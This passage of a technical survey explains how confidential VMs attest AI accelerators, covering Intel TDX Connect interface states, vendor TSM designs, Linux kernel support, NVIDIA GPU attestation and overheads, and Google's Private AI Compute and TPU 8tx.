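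The protocol relies on a trusted component at each end. On the host, the TEE Security Manager (TSM) protects the confidential VMs and controls which interface can reach which VM's memory. On the accelerator, the Device Security Manager (DSM) tracks the state of each interface and enforces the rules for it. The two exchange TDISP messages inside their SPDM session. Intel's revised TDX Connect specification (2025) describes four states an interface can be in and how it moves between them.

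An interface begins in CONFIG_UNLOCKED, the state in which the hypervisor sets up the card, for instance by choosing the addresses where its registers will appear. The interface should not hold secrets yet, and it rejects memory requests from a confidential VM.

When setup is complete, the hypervisor asks the TSM to lock the interface. The TSM produces a LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST, which the hypervisor delivers to the DSM. The DSM checks that the settings meet its security requirements, ties the interface to an IDE stream and moves it to CONFIG_LOCKED. The hypervisor may still be able to write to some registers after this, but the DSM monitors for changes, and a forbidden change moves the interface into the error state.

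Now the VM can inspect an interface whose settings will hold still. In the sequence that Intel laid out in 2023, it goes through these steps:

1. The hypervisor hands the VM the accelerator's certificates and measurements. The VM computes a hash of them and asks the TDX module whether it matches the hash on record from the SPDM session. If the hypervisor substituted another card's papers, the hashes differ.
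2. The VM decides whether this chip and this firmware are acceptable, by the methods in the previous section.
3. The VM requests a device interface report. The DSM supplies it through the SPDM session, so the hypervisor cannot alter it. The report gives the settings of the interface, including its ranges of registers and memory and the order in which they belong.
4. The VM asks the TDX module to accept each page in the report. The module compares the page with the mapping that the hypervisor made earlier, and a swapped or redirected page fails.
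5. The VM accepts the DMA mapping, which has been pending, and unusable, until this point.
6. The VM asks for a START_INTERFACE_REQUEST, and the DSM moves the interface to RUN.

The VM rejects an accelerator by not taking the last step, which is to start its interface. An interface that never reaches RUN has no access to private memory, and no other party can start it for the VM. The TDX module lets the hypervisor generate only the messages that lock an interface, stop it or ask for its state. Only the VM can use the messages that fetch the report and start the interface.

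In the RUN state, the accelerator can read the weights directly from private memory, and the VM can write to the accelerator's registers. The decision applies only to this VM, so a second customer's VM using another virtual function on the same card has to do its own inspection. Both VMs then depend on the accelerator to keep their data apart, which nothing on the host can fully check. If the accelerator used the wrong requester ID for a transfer, it could read one customer's memory on the other's instructions.

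An interface enters the fourth state, ERROR, when the DSM detects a security violation, such as a change to the interface's settings while it is locked or running. Suppose that during a job the hypervisor rewrites the register that sets where the accelerator's memory appears in the address map. Intel expects the device to treat this as an error. The device then rejects the VM's memory requests, so the customer's job fails, but it must not reveal any of the VM's data that it still holds, including the weights.

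The hypervisor can also end the accelerator's access in an orderly way with STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST. The DSM lets outstanding packets finish and takes the interface out of service. The TDX module will not give the accelerator's pages to another VM until the hypervisor has removed the old mappings and flushed the processor's cached copies of them, which prevents the attack using an accomplice VM described earlier. If the card has stopped responding, the host disables its IDE stream before reclaiming the pages.

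The 2023 specification also limits what the first generation of TDX Connect covers. It excludes interrupts, the signals a device sends when it has finished something, so a driver in the VM should not treat an interrupt as proof that the accelerator has done its work. Two accelerators may exchange protected data over PCIe only through the processor, not directly through a switch. An operator must detach a running VM's devices before moving it to another server. The specification leaves devices that share the processor's cache over CXL for a later generation.

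### Who runs the SPDM session on each processor

TDISP defines what a TSM must do but leaves each processor design to supply one. The TSM runs the SPDM session, creates the link keys and confirms the certificates to the VM, so a compromised TSM could present any card as a genuine accelerator. It is therefore inside the trust boundary of every confidential VM that uses a device on that machine.

| Host technology | Component that runs the SPDM session | Where it runs |
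|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | TDX module | On the main processor, in a protected mode |
| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware of the AMD Secure Processor | On a small separate processor inside the CPU |
| Arm CCA device assignment | Realm Management Monitor (RMM) | On the main processor, in a protected mode |
| RISC-V CoVE-IO | TEE Security Manager | On the main processor, in a protected mode |

Intel changed its design for the first row. The 2023 TDX module could not be interrupted while running, and the SPDM key exchange takes a lot of computation, so Intel moved the exchange to a provisioning agent, a special confidential VM that the hypervisor launches like any other. The module held a hash of the approved agent and accepted session keys only from that agent. The agent was therefore inside every customer's trust boundary, but the customer's attestation report did not list it explicitly. The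 overview in the 2025 specification no longer includes the agent and has the module manage the session itself. Xu (2026) explains in *PCI/TSM*, a set of Intel patches for the Linux kernel, that this became practical because the module now has extensions for long operations that the processor can interrupt.

AMD did not face the same problem, because its security firmware runs on a dedicated processor. The host's kernel communicates with the firmware through the Secure Processor driver, which registers with Linux as the TSM in AMD's patches from November 2025. An AMD customer trusts the company's firmware for the session, much as an Intel customer trusts the TDX module.

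It is harder to say whom the customer trusts on Arm, because Arm specifies the RMM but other companies build the processors and servers that run it. The customer therefore has to know whose build of the RMM is on the machine. In *coco/TSM*, a set of Linux patches from April 2026, the VM asks the RMM for digests of the accelerator's certificate, its measurements, its interface report and the opening SPDM messages, and checks them against the copies that arrived through the untrusted host. It enables DMA only if they match. This follows the same principle as Intel's step 1, but checking the opening messages also lets the VM confirm which algorithms the two chips agreed on.

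RISC-V is an open processor design that any company may implement. CoVE, its scheme for confidential VMs, has a component named the TEE Security Manager, and CoVE-IO also makes that component responsible for devices. As with Arm, you can infer little about who wrote the code in a particular server from its architecture.

In all four designs, the hypervisor only relays messages between the VM and the TSM. The commit log of the Linux kernel's *drivers/pci/tsm.c* (2025), the file that contains the shared TSM code, describes this path as pure transport and states that the messages' contents must not matter to the host kernel. The TSM guarantees that the VM sees the real certificates, measurements and report, but does not evaluate them.

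### What works in late 2026

The host hardware is on sale. Xeon 6 server processors with performance cores support TDX Connect, according to Intel's Japanese product page. Software has taken longer. When Intel announced the feature, it expected host operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025, and it named NVIDIA's Blackwell as a platform that would support direct access. NVIDIA's previous generation, which includes the H100, uses bounce buffers instead.

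Many cloud hosts and most confidential VMs run Linux. Its developers divided the work into four phases, which Kardashevskiy (2026), an AMD engineer, lists in the cover letter to his patches. Phase 1 encrypts the PCIe link and involves only the host. Phase 2 adds the lock and accept steps and the interface report. Phase 3 adds protected MMIO and DMA, which requires changes to the kernel's virtualization and IOMMU code. Phase 4 adds device attestation, with certificates and measurements. AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V developers are building the common parts together.

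Linux 6.19, the first release with any of this, contains the shared TSM code and link encryption for AMD, one of the three vendors with working implementations. The merge message describes link encryption through a TSM as the only method that will work across processor architectures for the foreseeable future. Even an operator who has no confidential VMs and only wants protection against someone tapping the PCIe slot has to use the same trusted firmware. According to the message, Linux users get authenticated devices and encrypted links first, and full device assignment later.

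The 6.19 code also has hooks for the later phases. One ties an interface to a confidential VM, which corresponds to the locked state, and another carries the VM's requests to the TSM. These hooks do nothing until a vendor's driver and the kernel's memory management support them. In a mirror of the source for 7.2-rc5, a test release from the summer of 2026, the shared file had not changed since November 2025.

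Kardashevskiy's February 2026 patches implement phase 2 for AMD. An administrator inside the VM writes to one file to lock the accelerator and to another to accept it, then loads the accelerator's driver. According to the patches' instructions, DMA to encrypted memory should then work right away. The patches depend on other code that was not yet in the main kernel, so this is a developer's test setup that a customer could not install.

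Intel's support has progressed more slowly. Xu's 31 patches of March 2026 cover only link encryption, as a first step towards device assignment, and Xu called the plan to get them into Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". A small part, *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026), went into the kernel's development branch for TDX in May. It creates a virtual device to represent the TDX module, which has no hardware device of its own. A reviewer, Ackerley Tng, was still commenting on the March patches on 4 July. One reason for the pace may be that the interface between the kernel and the TDX module is still changing. As of October 2026, Intel's list of TDX documents included a new specification of this interface, dated September, which supports a "simplified" version of TDX Connect. It is open for public review, and Intel does not regard it as final.

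Arm's code is at an earlier stage. *ARM CCA Device Assignment support* (Aneesh Kumar K.V and colleagues, 2025) is a first set of 38 patches posted as a request for comments, the label kernel developers use for work they do not yet propose to merge. The April 2026 patches for the VM's side still had that label in their fourth version. RISC-V was not among the three vendors with implementations at the time of Linux 6.19.

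The newest kernel is 7.4. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*, reported its first test version on 1 November and expected the final release before the end of December. Phoronix's *AMD EPYC Zen 6 PML Support, ARM64 On s390 Merged*, an overview of the virtualization changes in that release, mentions further work on Arm confidential computing but not device assignment. This is weak evidence that device assignment was left out, since a news summary could easily omit a patch series. Its absence would matter more than usual because Larabel expects 7.4 to be the year's long-term support release, which many companies run for several years. Those companies will get anything left out of 7.4 later, or through backported patches.

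A cloud provider can run a kernel with its own patches, or a hypervisor that isn't Linux, and offer direct access before the main Linux kernel supports it. Its customers can still attest the processor and the accelerator, but they depend on the provider and the chip makers for code in the VM that the wider kernel community has not finished reviewing. Intel, at least, has a commercial reason to finish the work. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (2026) reported in October that the company will retire SGX, its older technology for protecting parts of a single application, and concentrate on TDX, with additions that include trusted device access.

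## How does the handshake work on NVIDIA GPUs?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best documented commercial accelerators that attest themselves to a confidential VM. NVIDIA introduced the feature in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. The company publishes white papers and guides, but most of the firmware and part of the driver software are closed. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the rest for the H100 by adding logging to the open-source parts of the driver, placing modified libraries underneath the closed parts, and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

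Because the H100 uses bounce buffers, the TSM plays no part, and NVIDIA's driver inside the VM runs the SPDM session instead.

### From power-on to running firmware

Four parts of the GPU matter here.

| Part of the GPU | NVIDIA's abbreviation | Job in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation processor | FSP | Starts first and checks the system processor's firmware |
| System processor | GSP | Takes commands from the driver and answers its SPDM messages |
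| Security processor | SEC2 | Produces the attestation report, sets up protected memory and wipes it |
| Copy engines | CE | Move data in and out of protected memory, encrypting and decrypting it |

The start-up sequence runs as follows.

1. The server's operator turns on confidential mode, through a PCIe command or the management controller. The setting takes effect at the next reset. NVIDIA explained in its 2023 white paper on the H100 that the reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it. Firmware also sets up a firewall that keeps the host out.
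2. The foundation processor starts from read-only code, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's own firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip, a Microchip CEC1736, that checks the same firmware.
3. The confidential VM boots and loads NVIDIA's driver, which brings the system processor's firmware with it as two images. The driver copies them to unprotected memory, where the GPU can fetch them, and sends the foundation processor the address of the first image with its hash, public key and signature.
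4. The foundation processor copies the first image, checks the signature and starts it.
5. The first image loads the second, much larger one into GPU memory, checks it in turn and launches it.

In step 3, the firmware passes through memory that the hypervisor can write to. This is safe against tampering because the GPU checks the signatures on its own copies, but the check doesn't keep out an old, flawed release. NVIDIA blocks some downgrades of the firmware stored on the board. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper system on board firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. The customer depends on attestation to detect any other outdated release.

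Nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm every detail of how the processors divide this work. Speakers at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2023 said the foundation processor handles attestation, but according to the company's patents, the security processor does. Gu and colleagues lean towards the patents' account, and argue that security is the same either way because both processors are inside the trust boundary.

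### Forty-four session keys

The driver and the system processor use the SPDM key exchange to establish a shared master secret. Both sides then derive 44 session keys from it.

| GPU component | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| System processor | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| Security processor | 6 | Work from applications (2), work from the operating-system kernel (2), memory wiping (2) |
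| Copy engines | 32 | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels (application and kernel) |

Software sends work to a copy engine through many queues, called channels. All channels of the same privilege level on one engine share a pair of keys, but each channel keeps its own counters, which protect against replayed messages as the counters in IDE do.

In the example job, the weights probably reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA encrypts them inside the VM with a copy-engine key and leaves the ciphertext in a bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks its tag and decrypts the weights into the Compute Protected Region, the part of GPU memory that the firewall blocks the host from accessing. The weights stay unencrypted there. In 2023, NVIDIA considered memory inside the chip's own package safe from common physical attack tools.

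"Likely" is necessary because this part of CUDA is closed source. Gu and colleagues saw it collect the keys and call OpenSSL, a standard cryptography library, but they rated the security of the path as unknown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) later read 8.25 GiB back from a B200 and recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption code, which handled 8.44 GiB in total. So bulk data seems to leave the GPU encrypted, at least on that driver, though they were studying performance and did not look for leaks.

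The keys last as long as the driver stays loaded. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that the driver normally shuts down when nothing is using the GPU, which destroys the keys. The GPU must then be reset and wiped before it can open another SPDM session, so NVIDIA tells operators to keep the driver loaded permanently.

### Checking the report

The verifier may be a program inside the VM or a service that NVIDIA runs. The local version works like this:

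1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates.
2. It discards the root it received and puts its own stored copy in its place, so that a compromised driver cannot bring a false chain with a false root.
3. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
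4. It requests the attestation report. This contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a firmware component or a configuration, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. It checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate.
6. It uses the version numbers to download two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for the driver and one for the card's firmware. A manifest is NVIDIA's signed list of reference values. It has its own certificate chain, which ends at another root certificate that the verifier already holds.
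7. It compares the records with the values the manifests allow. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
8. If everything matches, the VM's user can switch the GPU to its ready state, which permits work.

The key that signs the report follows the DICE pattern. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the chip's fuses. At each full reset, the GPU mixes a fused secret with firmware measurements to derive the attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues say this certificate holds the public key and mention no firmware hash. If the certificate has no such hash, a verifier could not use it to catch firmware that got past secure boot and reported false hashes.

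The other verifier is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The VM's software picks a random nonce of at least 128 bits, obtains a signed report that includes it, and sends both to the service over an encrypted connection. The service runs much the same checks and returns a signed token. The relying party verifies the token with the service's public key and applies its own policy.

In the 2023 description, the service compares the measurements and then uses a policy engine that can still approve a GPU with some mismatches if NVIDIA already knows about them. The service also stores nonces for 24 hours to reject repeats, but each server instance keeps its own list, so a replayed report sent to another instance might get through. A relying party should therefore choose a fresh nonce itself and check that the answer matches it.

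The service also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind a manifest. If NVIDIA finds a flaw in a release, it can revoke the certificate, and every later attestation of that release through the service will fail without each customer having to raise a minimum version number. A local verifier on a machine without internet access won't detect the revocation, and NVIDIA acknowledged in 2023 that such a verifier may use stale revocation data.

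Running the check locally removes the need to trust the service, but users must still trust NVIDIA because it certifies the GPU's identity, signs its firmware and publishes the values that count as correct.

### The keys exist before the GPU passes

Sources disagree about whether the session keys exist before the GPU has passed attestation. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases them only after the attestation chain validates. In NVIDIA's own documents, the keys come first. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) divides the process into eight steps. The driver sets up the SPDM session and the shared key in step 5, attestation is step 6, and CUDA programs may run from step 7. In the operations guide, the driver also establishes the shared keys during its SPDM phase. Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the key exchange comes just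 before or just after the system processor's main firmware starts, but both are before attestation.

The GPU and the VM set up their session keys first, and attestation then decides whether the GPU may do any work. The belief that attestation comes first may come from confusing session keys with model decryption keys, which do have to wait. In a 2026 post on its developer blog, NVIDIA describes how an owner can send model decryption keys to the VM after attestation.

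The VM therefore briefly has an encrypted channel to a chip it hasn't verified. This does no harm if the VM sends no secrets over the channel during that time and the report comes from the chip at the other end, not from a genuine card elsewhere.

The GPU's ready state doesn't by itself prove that attestation succeeded. The driver sets this state to track whether the system has met the attestation requirements, and Gu and colleagues describe the switch as something the user can choose to do once the checks succeed. The GPU doesn't judge its own evidence in either account. If the weights belong to someone other than the VM's user, their owner shouldn't rely on the ready state. The owner can instead ask for the signed token, or confirm from the host processor's report that the VM started with software that attests the GPU before switching it on.

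### What the host can still see

In confidential mode, a firewall is supposed to stop the host from reading the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it as an attacker would, with a program that read the whole 16 MB window through which a host reaches an H100's registers. The program read four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in total. They ran it with confidential mode on and off.

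| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | the remaining 11.8% | 99.78% |

The firewall clearly hides nearly everything. Outsiders cannot tell what the 1,042 visible fields contain, because NVIDIA does not document most of its registers. Some of these fields support ordinary management of the card. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain each one. The scan only read registers, so it does not show which ones the host can still write to.

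They matched the traffic on the command channel between the driver and the system processor against 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit, then dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could. The commands and their replies were encrypted, but most of the metadata was not. The host could read the queue headers, the sequence numbers, the number of elements in each message and the table that gives the location of all these structures.

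That table is easy to find because its first entry is its own address, so an attacker can scan memory page by page for one that begins with its own address. The host can then follow the driver's activity and often identify the command in a message with more than one element. It can also change the read and write positions in the queues, which could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues consider this a possible partial loss of integrity. They don't report recovering any weights or prompts this way.

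There were also smaller weaknesses. Among 4,394 transfers between the driver and the system processor, those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing reveals something about transfer size. The security processor can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signal it sends after wiping memory is unprotected and the host could tamper with it.

Attestation would not flag any of this, because the exposed headers and signals are part of the design and a genuine H100 with approved firmware passes all 64 comparisons.

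The study tested a VM with only one H100, on a server with AMD host processors. The server held eight H100s, but its configuration did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. Because the firmware is closed, much of the paper's account of the GPU's interior is inferred from the outside, and for CUDA it offers what it calls "reasoned speculation". The software also keeps changing. Earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key that also had another use, and newer ones have separate keys for the purpose. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

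### Blackwell and Rubin

According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attesting a single Blackwell GPU involves the same steps and software as on Hopper, and the resulting token has the same contents. The driver's code suggests that Blackwell's security processor can start the system processor, which the foundation processor did on Hopper.

The larger change is that Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs. Hopper can give all eight GPUs in a server to one VM in a mode called Protected PCIe, which NVIDIA made generally available with driver 570 and board firmware 1.7.0, but that mode encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper included giving a VM part of an H100, but the 2025 guide lists Multi-Instance GPU, the feature that divides one GPU among several users, as unsupported. The guide also rules out GPUDirect RDMA, which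 lets a network card write straight into GPU memory.

Blackwell's hardware supports TDISP and link encryption, but buyers may not get direct access. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access as an alternative that needs a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as a future feature. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* listed single B200s in confidential VMs with a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for driver 590 as evidence that both the H100 and Blackwell generations still supported only that method. Asad and Grunseid, using the later driver 595.71.05, also found bounce buffers in use and described TDISP support as not yet shipping on their system. As of mid-2026, the published evidence indicates that Blackwell GPUs work in the same basic way as the H100.

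These sources don't cover Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The 2025 white paper covers Hopper and Blackwell, Gu and colleagues tested Hopper, and the 2026 benchmarks used Blackwell. Rubin's boot chain, certificates and performance overhead may differ, so anyone planning to attest a Rubin GPU should wait for NVIDIA's documentation.

### What protection costs

Computation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, because the chip works on unencrypted data in its own memory. The slowdown comes from moving data into and out of the GPU.

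Copying data to and from the GPU is much slower with protection on. In 2023, NVIDIA put the limit for the H100 at about 4 GB/s. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 10 GB/s for large transfers in one test, and in another 3.5 GB/s against 51.6 GB/s without protection. Extra threads didn't help because only about one processor core at a time encrypts for each GPU. At those rates, loading 100 GB of weights takes about 10 or 29 seconds, compared with 2 seconds without protection. The weights only need to be loaded once, since they then stay on the GPU.

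Starting work on the GPU also takes longer, because each small task a program launches must go through the encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per launch with protection and 3.45 without. Their simulation of one step in generating text needed about 181 launches, and protection increased its duration from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the launches as a single CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after one launch, the two durations were nearly equal (2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds).

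Their rule of thumb, 12 microseconds multiplied by the number of launches, predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds for this test. They measured 3.7 milliseconds, so it is safer to treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, as they also describe it.

Serving software can add to the slowdown because it normally copies each new token (a word or piece of a word) back to the host processor while the GPU computes the next one. With protection on, the copy blocks and the GPU has to wait for it to finish. With an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular serving program, a small model on one B200 lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput (tokens produced per second). With patches that move the copying to a separate thread, a larger model on one B200 lost less than 1 percent in most tests and 6.5 percent in the worst.

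NVIDIA published its own figures in 2026, measured on an HGX B300 server with a patched SGLang. The closest measurements by Asad and Grunseid are shown here for comparison.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Model | Tokens in / out per request | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,024 / 1,024 | 4 to 256 | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 8,192 / 1,024 | 4 to 256 | 1.0–3.6% |
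| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Qwen3.5-397B | 8k / 256 | 32 | 8.3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,024 / 256 | 32 | 14.4% |

NVIDIA summarises its results as "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, which is near the top of the 92.5 to 99 percent range in its table.

The second and third rows use the same model, and at 32 requests NVIDIA's loss was only 1.0 percent. The gap probably comes more from the workload than from dishonesty by either party. Asad and Grunseid asked for a quarter as many output tokens and switched off two optimisations for that run to isolate the effects of others. The MiniMax rows suggest how much output length matters. When several GPUs share a model, reading the prompt involves heavy encrypted traffic between them, and a long answer spreads that overhead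 over more tokens. A chatbot that writes long replies would therefore lose little, while a service that reads long documents and returns one-line labels could lose considerably more than the losses in NVIDIA's table.

The slowdown is larger for training. Asad and Grunseid found that a training step on eight B200s took 11 to 13 percent longer, and 24 percent longer with a compact 8-bit number format. They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

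Both sets of figures come from Intel hosts with the same NVIDIA driver and may not apply to AMD hosts. Asad and Grunseid are independent of NVIDIA but work at Confidential.ai, and their best results depend on patches from NVIDIA. They estimate that single runs vary by about two percentage points, so the difference between a 1 percent and a 3 percent loss may be noise.

Neither benchmark timed the handshake, because Asad and Grunseid excluded attestation and VM start-up, and NVIDIA measured servers that were already running. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up that adds nothing to individual requests. That is reasonable for a server that runs for weeks, but a provider that starts a new confidential VM for every short job would have to repeat the reset, memory wipe, key exchange and attestation each time. Nobody has published how long those steps take together.

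## How are TPUs and NPUs attested?

A company that rents an NVIDIA GPU can ask the chip for a signed report and verify it independently. Cloud companies design many other data-centre accelerators for their own servers, and they tend to run the verifier too. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are a well-documented example, because Google has described how it attests the servers that contain them and has paid outsiders to review the design.

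### Google's hardened TPU servers

In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on personal data from people's phones. Google's launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, mentions suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of voice recordings as early uses. In the example job, a company had to protect its weights from a cloud operator, but here Google owns both the weights and the cloud, and the secret is the phone user's data.

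Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) sets the goal that nobody but the user, not even Google, can access the user's data. Servers with ordinary processors do the work around the model, such as receiving requests and choosing a TPU server for each one. They run their software in confidential VMs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The TPU servers, which run the model, belong to the "hardened TPU platform" and rely on Google's own hardware for protection.

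Press reports have blurred this distinction. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025), for example, reported that both CPU and TPU workloads rely on an AMD-based TEE. The confusion starts in Google's brief, which introduces the AMD technology for "CPU and TPU workloads" in one sentence and places model serving on the hardened platform in the next. Google's diagram is clearer, marking the front-end servers with AMD SEV-SNP and the model servers with Titan, Google's own security chip.

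Google claims the hardened platform offers privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE", which is weaker than claiming it is a TEE. A TEE relies on hardware to shut administrators out, whereas Google describes removing the tools they could misuse from the TPU servers. Nobody can open a shell (a command line for running arbitrary programs), and the servers run only signed and authorised code. Attestation covers everything from the first replaceable code to the operating system. The operating system therefore seems to be inside the trust boundary, so a flaw in it could expose users' data even though Google had checked it.

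Google extended its security hardware to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, and calls the result the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Google's brief describes attestation between whole servers over a network. It doesn't explain how a TPU measures its own firmware, or whether the host processor checks the TPU before sending it data. Google may also use a chip-to-chip handshake like the one on NVIDIA's GPUs, but the brief doesn't describe one.

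### From boot to credentials

Google hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review the system. Its summary report, by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explains more of the mechanism than Google's brief does. Together they give this sequence:

1. Google provisions each server at the factory with keys bound to its Titan chip. When the server starts, it uses these keys to attest its software, from the first replaceable code up to the operating system.
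2. Google's own systems compare the evidence with internal reference values. A server that fails gets no credentials, so it cannot connect to the others.
3. Software in a confidential VM also creates a new key pair when it starts, and its attestation report includes the public key. Borg Prime, the central program that schedules work across Google's network, checks the report. It then signs a token saying that this key belongs to a genuine enclave running a particular software image. The tokens expire after a limited time.
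4. When two servers connect, they use ALTS, Google's internal encryption protocol, and each checks the other's credentials before any data moves.

This is mutual attestation. It is easier to arrange here than between a GPU and a rented VM because Google gives every server its identity and maintains one list of approved software for all of them.

The phone joins the chain at the front-end server. Google builds a public key into the phone's software, and a service called Keystore holds the private half. Keystore decrypts messages for the front-end server only if the server presents a valid token from Borg Prime, which has checked the server. The front-end server then checks the next server, and so on until the data reaches a TPU.

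In the design that NCC reviewed, the phone receives no evidence from the TPU. In RFC 9334 terms, Borg Prime is the verifier and the phone is the relying party. The phone gets the attestation result only indirectly, through a server's ability to use a key. If Borg Prime produced a false result, whether by mistake or because someone caused it deliberately, the phone would not detect anything unusual.

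### What NCC Group found

Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between the spring and autumn of 2025: 21 on the overall architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public summary. The AMD-based confidential computing platform, the phone apps and the implementation of ALTS itself were out of scope. The architecture review included the hardened TPU platform, but NCC's list of components examined in detail does not include the TPU's firmware or boot process. The review is therefore much better evidence about the protocols between servers than about the servers' hardware.

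Anderson and colleagues call Borg Prime "the central gatekeeper" because each server accepts another only if Borg Prime has vouched for it. They conclude that users get strong protection against malicious insiders, because data could leak only through Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and Google manages each under procedures meant to stop a single insider from compromising it. Google as a whole could still access the data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified front-end server that copies users' requests elsewhere.

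NCC considers this unavoidable. The chip that runs the model needs access to the data, so its maker could add a hidden way to leak it. In theory, Google could compute on data that stays encrypted, or split each job among independent companies so that none of them sees all the data. Both techniques work for small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but NCC estimates that AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation.

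This argument shows that users have to trust the maker of the hardware, but not that the maker must also operate the servers, run the verifier and keep the list of approved software. If another company had made the accelerators or controlled the verifier, Google would have needed that company's help to cheat. However, NCC says it knows of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out, and switching to a competitor's chips would hardly be commercially reasonable for Google.

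Some of NCC's findings concern safeguards that SPDM also uses. NCC found that Oak Session, the open-source library that protects the link between the phone and the front end, did not record a full transcript of the exchange. NCC rated the overall risk as low but could not determine whether anyone could exploit the gap, and Google was designing a fix. NCC also criticised a function that checks whether an attestation result belongs to the current session, because it reported success when no attestation had succeeded and there was nothing to check. This should not happen in normal use, but NCC advised Google to make the function fail in that case.

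The review also describes leaks that attestation cannot detect, because approved software can write private data to a log. Google had switched off core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory saved when it crashes. NCC watched over a shared screen as three programs crashed without producing one. The crash tool still gave developers access to the programs' error output, so NCC asked Google to show that private data never ends up there. Google replied that it removes private data automatically and tests the removal, though it could not rule out bugs. NCC could not check Google's answer independently.

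In September 2026, Google announced that Private AI Compute would gain a memory that lasts between sessions (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). The keys to this memory will stay on users' devices. Google also published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Devices will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data.

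This would address part of NCC's example. If phones refuse to connect to any server whose software is missing from the public record, Google could no longer deploy a modified front end without leaving evidence that researchers could find. Google published hashes of the service's application software in 2025, but outsiders could not then inspect the attestation evidence. A public record of software would not reveal a change to the TPU's circuits, so users would still have to trust Google as the chip maker.

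### TPU 8tx

Until late 2026, customers could not rent a TPU with confidential computing. On 9 November, Google and AMD announced TPU 8tx, a system for confidential inference and small-scale training. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, Google's training chip, but replaces the host processors with AMD's 5th-generation EPYC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

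According to AMD's press release, the processor's SEV technology and the TPU together extend protection to the accelerators. The system verifies an accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts and weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit between the host and the accelerators. For data in use on the TPU, the release mentions "hardware isolation" but not encryption, so the weights probably sit unencrypted in the TPU's own memory behind a barrier, as they do on NVIDIA's H100.

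The order of these steps matches TDISP, which AMD supports through SEV-TIO, but the release mentions neither. If 8tx uses TDISP, the hardware that answers SPDM messages and enforces the locked state must already be on the 8t chip or beside it on the board, because Google did not design a new chip. As far as researchers had found by mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still passed data through bounce buffers, so direct access would put 8tx ahead of them.

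The announcement did not include the protocol, the format of the evidence or any way for customers to verify it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that attestation details were missing, along with the price and the release date. Customers may eventually receive the TPU's signed measurements and Google's reference values, which would let them run their own verifier and write their own rules. If they receive only a statement from Google that the TPU passed, they would be in roughly the same position as users of Private AI Compute in 2025.

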